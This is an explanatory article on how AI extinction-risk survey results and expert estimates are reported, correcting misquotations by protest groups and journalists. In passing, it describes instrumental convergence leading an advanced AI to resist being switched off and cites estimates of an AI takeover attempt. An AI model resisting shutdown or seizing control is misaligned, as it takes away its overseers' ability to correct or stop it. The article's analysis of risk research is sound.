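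Some critics were suspicious of the 2023 survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money went to participants, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please a funder. AI Impacts published the questions and the anonymised answers, and Tom Adamczewski later reanalysed the answers and released his code, as *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced in December 2024. Readers can therefore check the calculations, but the public data can't show whether AI Impacts chose the right questions.

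A more basic objection is that the survey asked for probabilities at all. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, argues that asking for the probability of a ready-made scenario steers people towards extreme outcomes. The post is about a later and larger survey of AI researchers, in which a team at University College London (UCL) used open-ended questions. Grace criticises the UCL survey's sample, because only 4% of the people invited responded and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Those are real weaknesses, but they do not answer the objection to AI Impacts' questions.

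Open questions and probability questions measure different things. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of a flood of misinformation at 95% may name only misinformation when asked openly what worries her about AI. If asked for the probability of extinction, she will say 5%, even if she had not thought about extinction that day. Open questions are better for finding out what researchers spend their time worrying about. Only a probability question can produce a figure like 5%, and people will answer it whether or not they had an opinion beforehand.

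### A guess, and a guess about what?

Dietterich doubted that most participants were "performing a careful risk analysis", and AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their answers. Sixteen minutes for the whole questionnaire is too short for such an analysis. Grace calls the answers "rough estimates" and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. Grace and colleagues concede that their participants are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that specialists have often forecast poorly even in their own subjects. The researchers' answers also vary so widely that most must be far from the truth. The average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate, as it sometimes is when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but only if the errors roughly cancel out, and nobody can check whether they do here.

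Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. The first reason holds even if every estimate is wrong, because it depends only on what researchers believe. Second, governments already act on guesses when they decide whether to regulate AI, and guesses from well-informed people are often better than unstated ones. The second reason is harder to establish, because knowing how AI systems work surely helps with some steps of the argument for extinction, such as whether developers could control a much more capable system, but probably helps less with others, such as how governments would respond.

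The survey cannot separate extinction from disempowerment, and this is the limit that matters most for anyone quoting it. AI Impacts combined the two to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived, but it did not define "disempowerment" any further. One participant may have imagined a few survivors in hiding, and another a comfortable population with no say over its future. Nobody knows how much of a given answer was for literal extinction. Grace suspects that the share is low, since some participants mentioned other dangers in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. She accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Journalists made this mistake in January 2024 headlines that announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

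### Results from October 2023

Participants answered the 2023 survey less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. In the roughly fourteen months since the 2022 survey, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2060 to 2047. Opinions about the danger changed less. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The steady median is some reason to think the figure did not depend on one year's news, but it cannot show what researchers think in late 2026.

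The 2024 survey would provide more recent figures, but AI Impacts had not published its results by the end of October 2025, when Grace wrote that they were "coming soon". Other pollsters may have since published newer surveys. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That result concerns what should be done about AI and does not update the 5% figure.

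## Do protesters report the survey accurately?

Protesters usually copy the survey's numbers correctly, but they often attach them to the wrong question or to more people than answered it. The 19% that Stop AI cites is a real result, but the group exaggerated what it shows in several ways. PauseAI published a quotation about "most experts" that goes further than any result in the survey, although its web page on p(doom) reports the survey well. Journalists have made mistakes too, some of which made researchers look less worried than they were.

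### Stop AI's 19%

In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI wrote that 2,778 researchers "estimated that building AGI carries a 19% chance of causing human extinction". A footnote cites the page and table of the preprint. Of the three means in that table, only the highest, 19.4%, rounds to 19%. It comes from the version of the question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

Only 661 people answered that version. AI Impacts chose them at random, so if all 2,778 had answered it, the mean would probably have been within two points of 19.4%. The inflated headcount by itself therefore misleads readers little. But another 1,976 people answered the other two versions, which had lower means of 16.2% and 14.4%. The combined mean for all three versions is about 17% from 2,637 people, and it would be a fairer figure for a group that wants to represent the views of nearly everyone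 who took part.

The words "building AGI" are a bigger problem, because none of the three versions mentions AGI. The closest match is the separate question in which participants had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Nearly everyone answered it, and the mean probability they gave for an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" effect was 9%, less than half of Stop AI's figure.

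Stop AI also left out "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so its readers will think the whole 19% refers to extinction. The researchers are partly to blame, because the caption of the table Stop AI cites describes the answers as "the probability that AI causes human extinction". The results page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), introduces them in almost the same words. But the table does include the full question, just below the year headings.

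The release also omits the condition about losing control of AI, so Stop AI attributes to researchers an estimate they did not give. Stop AI could reply that the omission is harmless because the total risk from AI can't be smaller than the risk from one cause. The researchers arguably should have answered consistently with that logic, but they did not.

Finally, Stop AI doesn't say that 19% is a mean. At least half of the 661 researchers answered 10% or less, but "Researchers estimated 19%" sounds as if most of them gave roughly that figure.

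An accurate version would be: "In a 2023 survey, 661 AI researchers estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their average estimate was 19%, though at least half said 10% or less." This is much too long for a banner but would fit in a press release.

The 2025 claim was still better than the one it replaced. In October 2024 Stop AI announced that AI experts in polls had given a "14-30% chance" of extinction. Remmelt Ellen, one of its organisers, criticised this figure in a forum post, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. He explained that a colleague had taken the 14% from the AI Impacts survey and the 30% from a smaller survey with a self-selected sample, and that it made no sense to put a mean and a median in the same range. The colleague thought that researchers understated the risk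 because they did not want to believe their profession would end the world. Ellen answered that they might equally overstate it. He called asking people for p(doom) guesses "a lousy epistemic process" and preferred to examine their reasoning. His own reasoning led him to put the risk above 99%, far above the survey results, but he presented that figure as his own opinion.

### Median or mean?

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of extinction at 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 80 percent. The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 178, so the mean is 17.8%. These figures are close to the real results for "future AI advances", a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

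The median is the better guide to what an ordinary researcher thinks. Seven of the ten gave 10% or less, and the other three gave more than the mean. One careless or fanatical answer also moves the median less than the mean. If the researcher who said 80% had said 0% instead, the mean would fall from 17.8% to 9.8%, while the median would stay at 5%.

The median's stability is also a drawback, because it can stay the same when expert opinion changes in ways that matter to anyone deciding what to do about AI. If the four most worried of the ten researchers became certain that AI would kill everyone, the mean would jump to 41.8%, but the median would still be 5%.

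The argument for the mean is strongest when the aim is to calculate expected harm. Suppose a government trusts all ten researchers equally. To it, there is a one-in-ten chance that the correct figure is 80%, a one-in-ten chance that it is 50%, and so on. Averaging over these possibilities gives a 17.8% chance of extinction, or about 1.4 billion expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The median gives 400 million. A government that used the median would leave out most of the expected deaths, because they come mainly from the possibility that the pessimists are right.

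This argument depends on trusting every respondent equally. If the highest answers came from people who typed 50% to mean "no idea", or who had thought least carefully, the government should give those answers less weight, and the right figure would be lower. The survey also can't provide an expected number of deaths, because its questions combine extinction with disempowerment, which people might survive.

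However, a sceptic can't dismiss means altogether. Grace and colleagues average the participants' probability curves to forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and newspapers have quoted that date without complaint. Stop AI can fairly use a mean for the risk if it labels the figure as a mean, and preferably gives the median too.

### Do "most experts" say 10 to 50 percent?

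In its press release of February 2026, PauseAI quoted Stuart Russell as saying that "most experts" put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent if companies build a superintelligence. PauseAI was reporting what one expert said about the others, but it chose the quotation and published it without a source.

Russell didn't mention a survey, but the AI Impacts survey is an obvious one to test his claim against. For "most experts" to be right, more than half of the participants must have answered between 10% and 50%. On three of the four questions, the share who answered 10% or more was under half, at 38%, 41% and 47%. Only the question about losing control of AI reached 51%, and that includes people who answered above 50%. Answers to that question had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 26 percentage points, which is mathematically possible only if at least 2.5% of the group answered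 above 50%. So even on that question, fewer than 49% answered within Russell's range.

Russell also made superintelligence a condition, but none of the survey's four questions told participants to assume it. AI Impacts did ask 282 people how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 60%. It did not ask them what such machines would do to humanity.

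The condition should push estimates up. A researcher might believe that only a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, that there is a 60% chance of anyone building one, and that the overall chance of extinction is 5%. She would then have to put the chance of extinction if someone builds one at about 8.3% (5% divided by 60%). Some researchers who answered below 10% might therefore agree with Russell once they took his condition into account. The survey can't show how many, so it neither supports nor refutes his claim.

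Russell was probably thinking of a smaller group. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reported on his pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, given in December 2025. When a lawyer asked about a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, Russell referred to figures from "many leading experts" and named Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. He admitted he couldn't say where other widely quoted estimates came from. The phrase "many leading experts" describes people who have given figures in public, but two months later it had become "most experts".

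Russell could have made his argument without the stronger phrase. In the same testimony, he said that the extinction risk humanity would accept was closer to 1 in 100 million per year. The survey's median answer for the next 100 years was 5%, or roughly 1 in 2,000 per year, which is 50,000 times his limit. That is ample reason for alarm for anyone who accepts the limit, and even a figure of 50% would not persuade people who reject the survey as guesswork.

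PauseAI was more careful in an undated flyer, which lists well-known scientists who have warned of the danger but also states that "there is not complete consensus" and names Yann LeCun as a dissenter.

### PauseAI's list of estimates

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* is the group's most accurate account of the survey, and an informed sceptic could find little to object to in it. Its entry for machine learning researchers labels the figure as a mean from 2023 and adds that the medians were 5–10% and that the result depended on the design of the question. At the top of the page, PauseAI warns that people's figures are hard to compare because they define doom differently and often don't specify a period.

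The choice of names is less fair. PauseAI lists 22 individuals alongside four groups, with the highest estimates first, and 19 of the 22 appear above the machine learning researchers. A reader will conclude that experts typically give figures far higher than the survey found. The list could be skewed this way even if PauseAI didn't pick people for their high estimates, because people who find the question silly seldom publish a number. This selection effect is the most important thing to know about the list, and PauseAI doesn't warn readers about it.

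Many of the 22 are not AI researchers. They include Lina Khan, whom PauseAI describes as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, as well as the blogger Scott Alexander and the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. PauseAI's own founder, Joep Meindertsma, is also listed, with a figure of about 40%. The list states these people's occupations, but an index on a preview version of the site describes it as showing what AI researchers believe about extinction. PauseAI's French counterpart, Pause IA, goes further. It titles its list *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* ("p(doom) ranking of scientists") but includes Musk, Khan and Alexander.

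The order also differs between versions. The French list and a preview version of PauseAI's English list begin with LeCun, who thought doom less likely than an asteroid strike. The list on the group's main site begins with Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Neither man's estimate is typical, so both orders give readers an unrepresentative first impression. Listing the surveys above the individuals would be fairer.

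Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* offers another way to present estimates. It groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI would be enough, and marks those who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced systems. Unlike a ranking by size of estimate, this lets readers see why two people disagree.

PauseAI also lists more familiar dangers among the estimates: playing Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, BASE jumping every week for a year, and the yearly risk of a shark attack. These help readers who have no sense of what 15% means. But anyone can check that one pull of the trigger carries a one-in-six chance of death, because a revolver has six chambers, and the AI risk estimates can't be checked this way. Hinton, who is on the list, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just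 making a wild guess", as Axios reported.

Placing the two kinds of number side by side matters because lay readers already tend to confuse them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company. It said the public hears the same figure as a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Russell invited the same confusion when he told PauseAI that the experts' range was equivalent to Russian roulette with everyone on the planet.

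### Other people's mistakes

Some journalists have made the survey sound more reassuring than it was. Felton (2024) wrote in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* that the "mean prediction" was 5% both for future AI advances in general and for the next 100 years. Those were the medians, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. Stop AI, by contrast, gave a mean without saying it was one, so a reader who compared the two would think that one of them had invented a number.

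Decrypt, a technology news site, made a worse mistake when it reported that only about 5% of researchers saw a high chance of extinction. It mistook a probability of 5% for a share of researchers. At least half of the researchers put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5% or more, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, put it at 10% or more. Even on the question that drew the lowest estimates, about one in ten put it at 25% or more.

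The researchers themselves made one mistake that overstated participants' concern. Their preprint states in one place that up to 51.4% of participants gave a "greater than 10%" chance, and in others that they gave 10% *or more*. Only "10% or more" can be right, because the median for that question was exactly 10%, so no more than half of the participants can have answered above it. The difference matters because 10% is a round number that many people choose. Grace and colleagues repeated the mistake in the 2025 journal version, after peer review.

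### A wording both sides could accept

Reporting the share of researchers who gave an answer at or above some threshold avoids the dispute over averages, because it doesn't imply that they agreed on one number. Grace's own summary, in AI Impacts' FAQ, is that the median view gives "at least a 5% chance" of extinction or something similar. Many readers won't know what "median view" means, but a speaker can say instead that at least half of the answers were 5% or higher. This is true of all four questions, so the speaker can't be accused of picking the most convenient one.

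Protesters and informed sceptics could both accept this sentence: "In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, at least half of those who answered put the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, at 5% or more." A sceptic who thinks the answers are worthless guesses can still agree that researchers gave them. A protester who thinks 5% is far too low can accept it too, because "or more" includes the many researchers who said 10% or higher.

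A placard needs something shorter: "Half of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least a 5% risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment."

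## Do other groups of experts give similar answers?

Other groups of experts give very different answers. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5%. Forecasters with good track records have put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, while leading figures in AI safety have put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25%. Some of the gap arises because pollsters define the catastrophe differently and set different deadlines, and much of the rest arises because they ask different people.

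### The 3% who worry most about extinction

The University College London (UCL) survey, probably the largest of AI researchers, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability, and let people answer in their own words. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories, with up to three per reply. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% came under "alignment and control", the problem of making AI follow human values and stay under human control.

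No single worry was common. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Environmental harm came up in only 1.3% of replies, less than half as often as existential risk, but that doesn't mean the other researchers think AI does no environmental harm. The total also depends on how the team divided its categories, since it counted advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to the first two categories gives at most 12%, because one reply could count more than once.

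Every researcher in the UCL survey could believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, even though only 3.4% named extinction as their greatest worry. The UCL result therefore does not contradict the AI Impacts result, but it does contradict the claim that extinction is the greatest worry of most AI researchers. Sceptics also misquote the survey if they say that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction, because researchers who named a different greatest worry may also worry about extinction.

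Sceptics can make a better argument from another UCL result. When the team asked researchers to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said that the benefits were greater or that the two were balanced, and only 9% said that the risks were greater. Someone who really believed that AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone might well be in the 9%. Many of the 87% might give a far lower probability, might not have thought of extinction when they answered, or might have thought the benefits justified the risk. Researchers often expect both high risks and high benefits, as 40.9% did in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues cite.

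O'Donovan's team criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and for asking questions that hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. The team recommends that policymakers work on risks the public already cares about, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The team's own survey gives little support to that advice, because a count of people's greatest worries can't show how likely any of them is to come true.

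### Two response rates for one survey

People quote the UCL survey's response rate as either 7.6% or about 4%, and both figures are correct. The team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI papers on a large preprint site. Of these, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. Grace used the lowest rate when she criticised the survey. She also criticised the missing fifth of completed questionnaires. According to the paper, the team kept only those from people who had ticked a consent box, which probably explains the gap.

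AI Impacts' response rate of 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question. The more comparable figure for the UCL survey is 7.6%, about half as high. UCL did not pay respondents, sent two reminders and offered the survey only in English. O'Donovan's team acknowledges that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field perfectly.

The researchers UCL surveyed also came from a broader group, which included social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool in other fields. They took part in June and July 2024, and UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) first published the results in March 2025. A campaigner who calls the 3% a 2026 finding is therefore using the date of a later paper for opinions given in 2024.

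### A tournament for forecasters

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually about geopolitics. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a forecasting tournament for superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity. It had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A prize for correctly predicting extinction by 2100 could never be collected, so on questions about the distant future the institute rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

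The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as high. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The same group of about 30 AI experts thus had a median four times as high for this outcome as for extinction.

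Participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither side changed its opinion much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if people were weighing the evidence impartially. It is easier to explain if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on a question where nobody will prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

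Some of the near-term questions now have answers, and superforecasters did worse than specialists on the ones about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave the outcomes on four measures of AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

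A protester can fairly use this against the 0.38%, because someone who expects AI to improve slowly will probably also expect less danger from it. But this is far from refuting the estimate, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, including ones on subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views on long-term risks. So far, track records give no good reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction.

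### One in 30 million

The experiment with lightning odds, part of the same project, produced the most awkward result for anyone who quotes these percentages. Karger's team asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the team showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, from a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer the same question in the form "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 30 million.

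Since 2% is 1 in 50, the second answer is 600,000 times lower. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell even further, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. No plausible change in people's beliefs about AI between the two surveys could explain such a drop.

The team changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Either could have biased the answers. People asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers from 1 to 99, whereas people who have just read about lightning and presidents are thinking about very rare events, so the lower answer isn't necessarily closer to what people believe.

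In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace asks whether answers given after such prompting are any more reliable, and says that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. She also asks what the higher answers in her own survey would mean if 5% stood for something below 1%. Many AI researchers answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny numbers.

The graduates may still have had no probability in mind and made one up to suit the scale. They were laypeople, whereas AI experts may have firmer opinions and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities, so both groups would probably change their answers less. But even a change by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the graduates' change, would turn the AI experts' 3% into 1 in 20,000.

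### What counts as a catastrophe?

More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer questions about AI every month or so. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The different kinds of expert gave similar answers to questions about AI progress, so a critic can't dismiss the results as the opinion of one profession.

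For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. That would mean over 800 million deaths, but up to 90% of humanity could survive. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and a 10% chance if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

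The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, so protesters who quote it without that condition misstate it. They also can't multiply it by the panel's probability of rapid progress, because the institute did not ask for that probability directly. In 2025 it had asked experts to predict what share of panellists would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030, and the average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected its wording after readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

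The same experts gave a much higher figure when the threshold for catastrophe was lower. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters put the chance at 70%, so their low estimates of extinction do not come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives figures that sound even more alarming. In late 2025 a team surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. On average, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from cyberattacks to inequality, at least a 10% chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if organisations took no further precautions.

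But a catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave only a 1% chance to the deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2030, even with rapid progress. These results are compatible. But a campaigner who has seen both could write that "experts give AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe", and readers would not know whether that meant a very expensive cyberattack or 800 million deaths.

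### Asking people who already worry

People who work on AI risk professionally give the highest estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Of those who replied, 59 agreed to publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

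The question was worded like the one from AI Impacts but did not mention AI, so it covers all causes. One participant was thinking partly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and expected disempowerment to account for most of the risk. As with the 2023 survey, nobody knows how much of the 25% was for literal extinction.

These differences are too small to explain why the median is five times that of AI Impacts. A selection effect, in which the people who answer differ from the group they are taken to represent, probably explains more. Someone who thinks advanced AI is centuries away, or easy to control, has little reason to spend a career on making it safe, and so is unlikely to become a leader in the field or be invited to a summit on existential threats. This had already excluded most sceptics before the organisers sent out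 their survey. Even the lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey.

The 25% figure is a sound report of what safety leaders think. It misleads only when someone presents the 59 leaders as a sample of AI experts in general. The organisers themselves warned that the group was self-selected, but that doesn't prove the leaders wrong. They may have gone into the field because they understood the danger before others did.

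Sceptical groups can be just as selective. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute deliberately chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the two groups can't show how divided experts are as a whole. Either figure would look impressive if it were quoted alone as "what experts think".

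### Ignorance or self-selection?

AI safety specialists might be more worried because they know more. Field (2025) tested part of this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people who work on or study AI. About two-thirds were academics, and roughly ten were safety researchers. He asked whether they knew certain AI safety terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about the risks.

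Many had never come across the standard arguments. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. This idea is a main reason safety researchers expect an advanced system to resist being switched off. Only 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

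Field describes experts as broadly divided between those who see AI as a tool that people will keep controlling and those who see it as an agent that may develop its own aims. The first group knew less about safety research, and he suggests that their scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

There is only weak evidence that experts who know more about AI safety are more concerned about catastrophic risks, a conclusion protesters would like. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). Part of this small correlation may come from the ten or so safety researchers, most of whom firmly rejected the statement.

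Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about AI risk and learn its vocabulary, while people who find the subject silly don't bother. Similarly, someone who can define transubstantiation is more likely than average to be Catholic, but few would conclude that atheists don't believe in it only because they haven't heard of it. The AI Impacts survey has the same ambiguity, since the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave higher estimates there too.

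Field also ran a small experiment that could have separated the two explanations. Participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and then answered his questions again. If unfamiliarity caused the scepticism, the warnings should have reduced it. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was small enough to be chance. A text that takes under five minutes to read can't teach people much, and only 87 people reached this stage, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter either.

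Field also found that 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", which campaigners may be more tempted to cite. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants agreed with both statements. People can think a risk is small and still believe researchers should be concerned about it. Field's response rate was only about 10%, and he acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

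### What protesters can infer from the spread

| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts: 655 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction-level outcome from AI within 100 years | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues: 3,718 AI researchers | June–July 2024 | Greatest worry about AI | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
| Tournament: 88 superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
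| Tournament: 29 AI experts | June–October 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | Published 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 2% |
| College graduates, asked for "1 in X" | Published 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 1 in 30 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 22 people chosen for their disagreement | Published 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptical) |
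| Field: 111 AI experts | Published 2025 | Should AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| MIT: 272 experts on AI risk | Late 2025 | "Catastrophic" outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Summit survey: 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
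| Forecasting Research Institute: expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |

Protesters can infer that people who don't campaign about extinction are also concerned about it. Even the superforecasters, the more sceptical side of the tournament, put the risk at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, which amounts to roughly 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. A protester who wants to persuade doubters may do better with this figure than with the safety leaders' 25%, because nobody can say that she picked the most frightened experts.

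The "1 in X" experiment weakens even this argument. When both estimates are spread over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' is nearly 5,000 times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year, but the graduates' 1 in 30 million is well below it. The argument that every estimate implies an unacceptable risk therefore depends on trusting the estimates people give as percentages more than those they give as odds. That may be reasonable for experts, but nobody has shown that it is.

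Averaging the table would be a mistake because the rows are about different outcomes. The lowest and highest figures depend on which groups the pollsters surveyed, so the spread is not like the IPCC's range for global warming, and another survey of safety leaders or superforecasters would not narrow it.

A protester also can't tell from the table which group is right. The safety leaders have thought about the problem longest but were the most likely to be worried from the start. The superforecasters have better records on other subjects but underestimated AI. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters at least answered the same question at the same time, so protesters and sceptics could both accept this sentence: "In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.4%."

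## How much weight do warnings from Hinton, Bengio and company insiders carry?

Warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and AI company employees are strong evidence that people who know the technology well sincerely fear it, but much weaker evidence for any particular probability of extinction. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's AI systems, and employees see systems that outsiders can't, but none of them has a record of forecasting social catastrophes. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried about extinction.

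### Hinton's two figures

Campaigners quote Hinton as putting the risk at 10 to 20 percent or at more than 50 percent. He gave both figures in one answer in a June 2024 interview. He said he thought the existential risk was "more than 50%" but added, "I don't say that because there's other people think it's less". He then offered 10 to 20 percent as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

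The higher figure is Hinton's own judgement, and the lower one is his judgement after allowing for his colleagues' views. He can honestly give the lower figure, and others can honestly quote the higher one as long as they explain that he later lowered it and why.

Campaigners have left out that explanation. ControlAI includes Hinton's remark that other people think the risk is lower, but not the 10 to 20 percent figure. The companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes only the part about more than 50 percent.

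Hinton has since repeated the lower range. When a BBC radio presenter asked him in December 2024 whether his views on an AI apocalypse had changed, he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." NDTV reported this as the chance of human extinction within 30 years and called it an increase from his earlier estimate of 10%, though "Not really" suggests that Hinton saw little change.

Stop AI's press release of July 2025, seven months after the BBC interview, gave two figures, both of them from the higher estimates. The first was even odds that AI will attempt a takeover within five to twenty years. Even odds of an attempt are compatible with a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, because an attempt can fail. If extinction could come only from such an attempt, and the difference in periods is ignored, those two estimates imply that an attempt would have a 20 to 40 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

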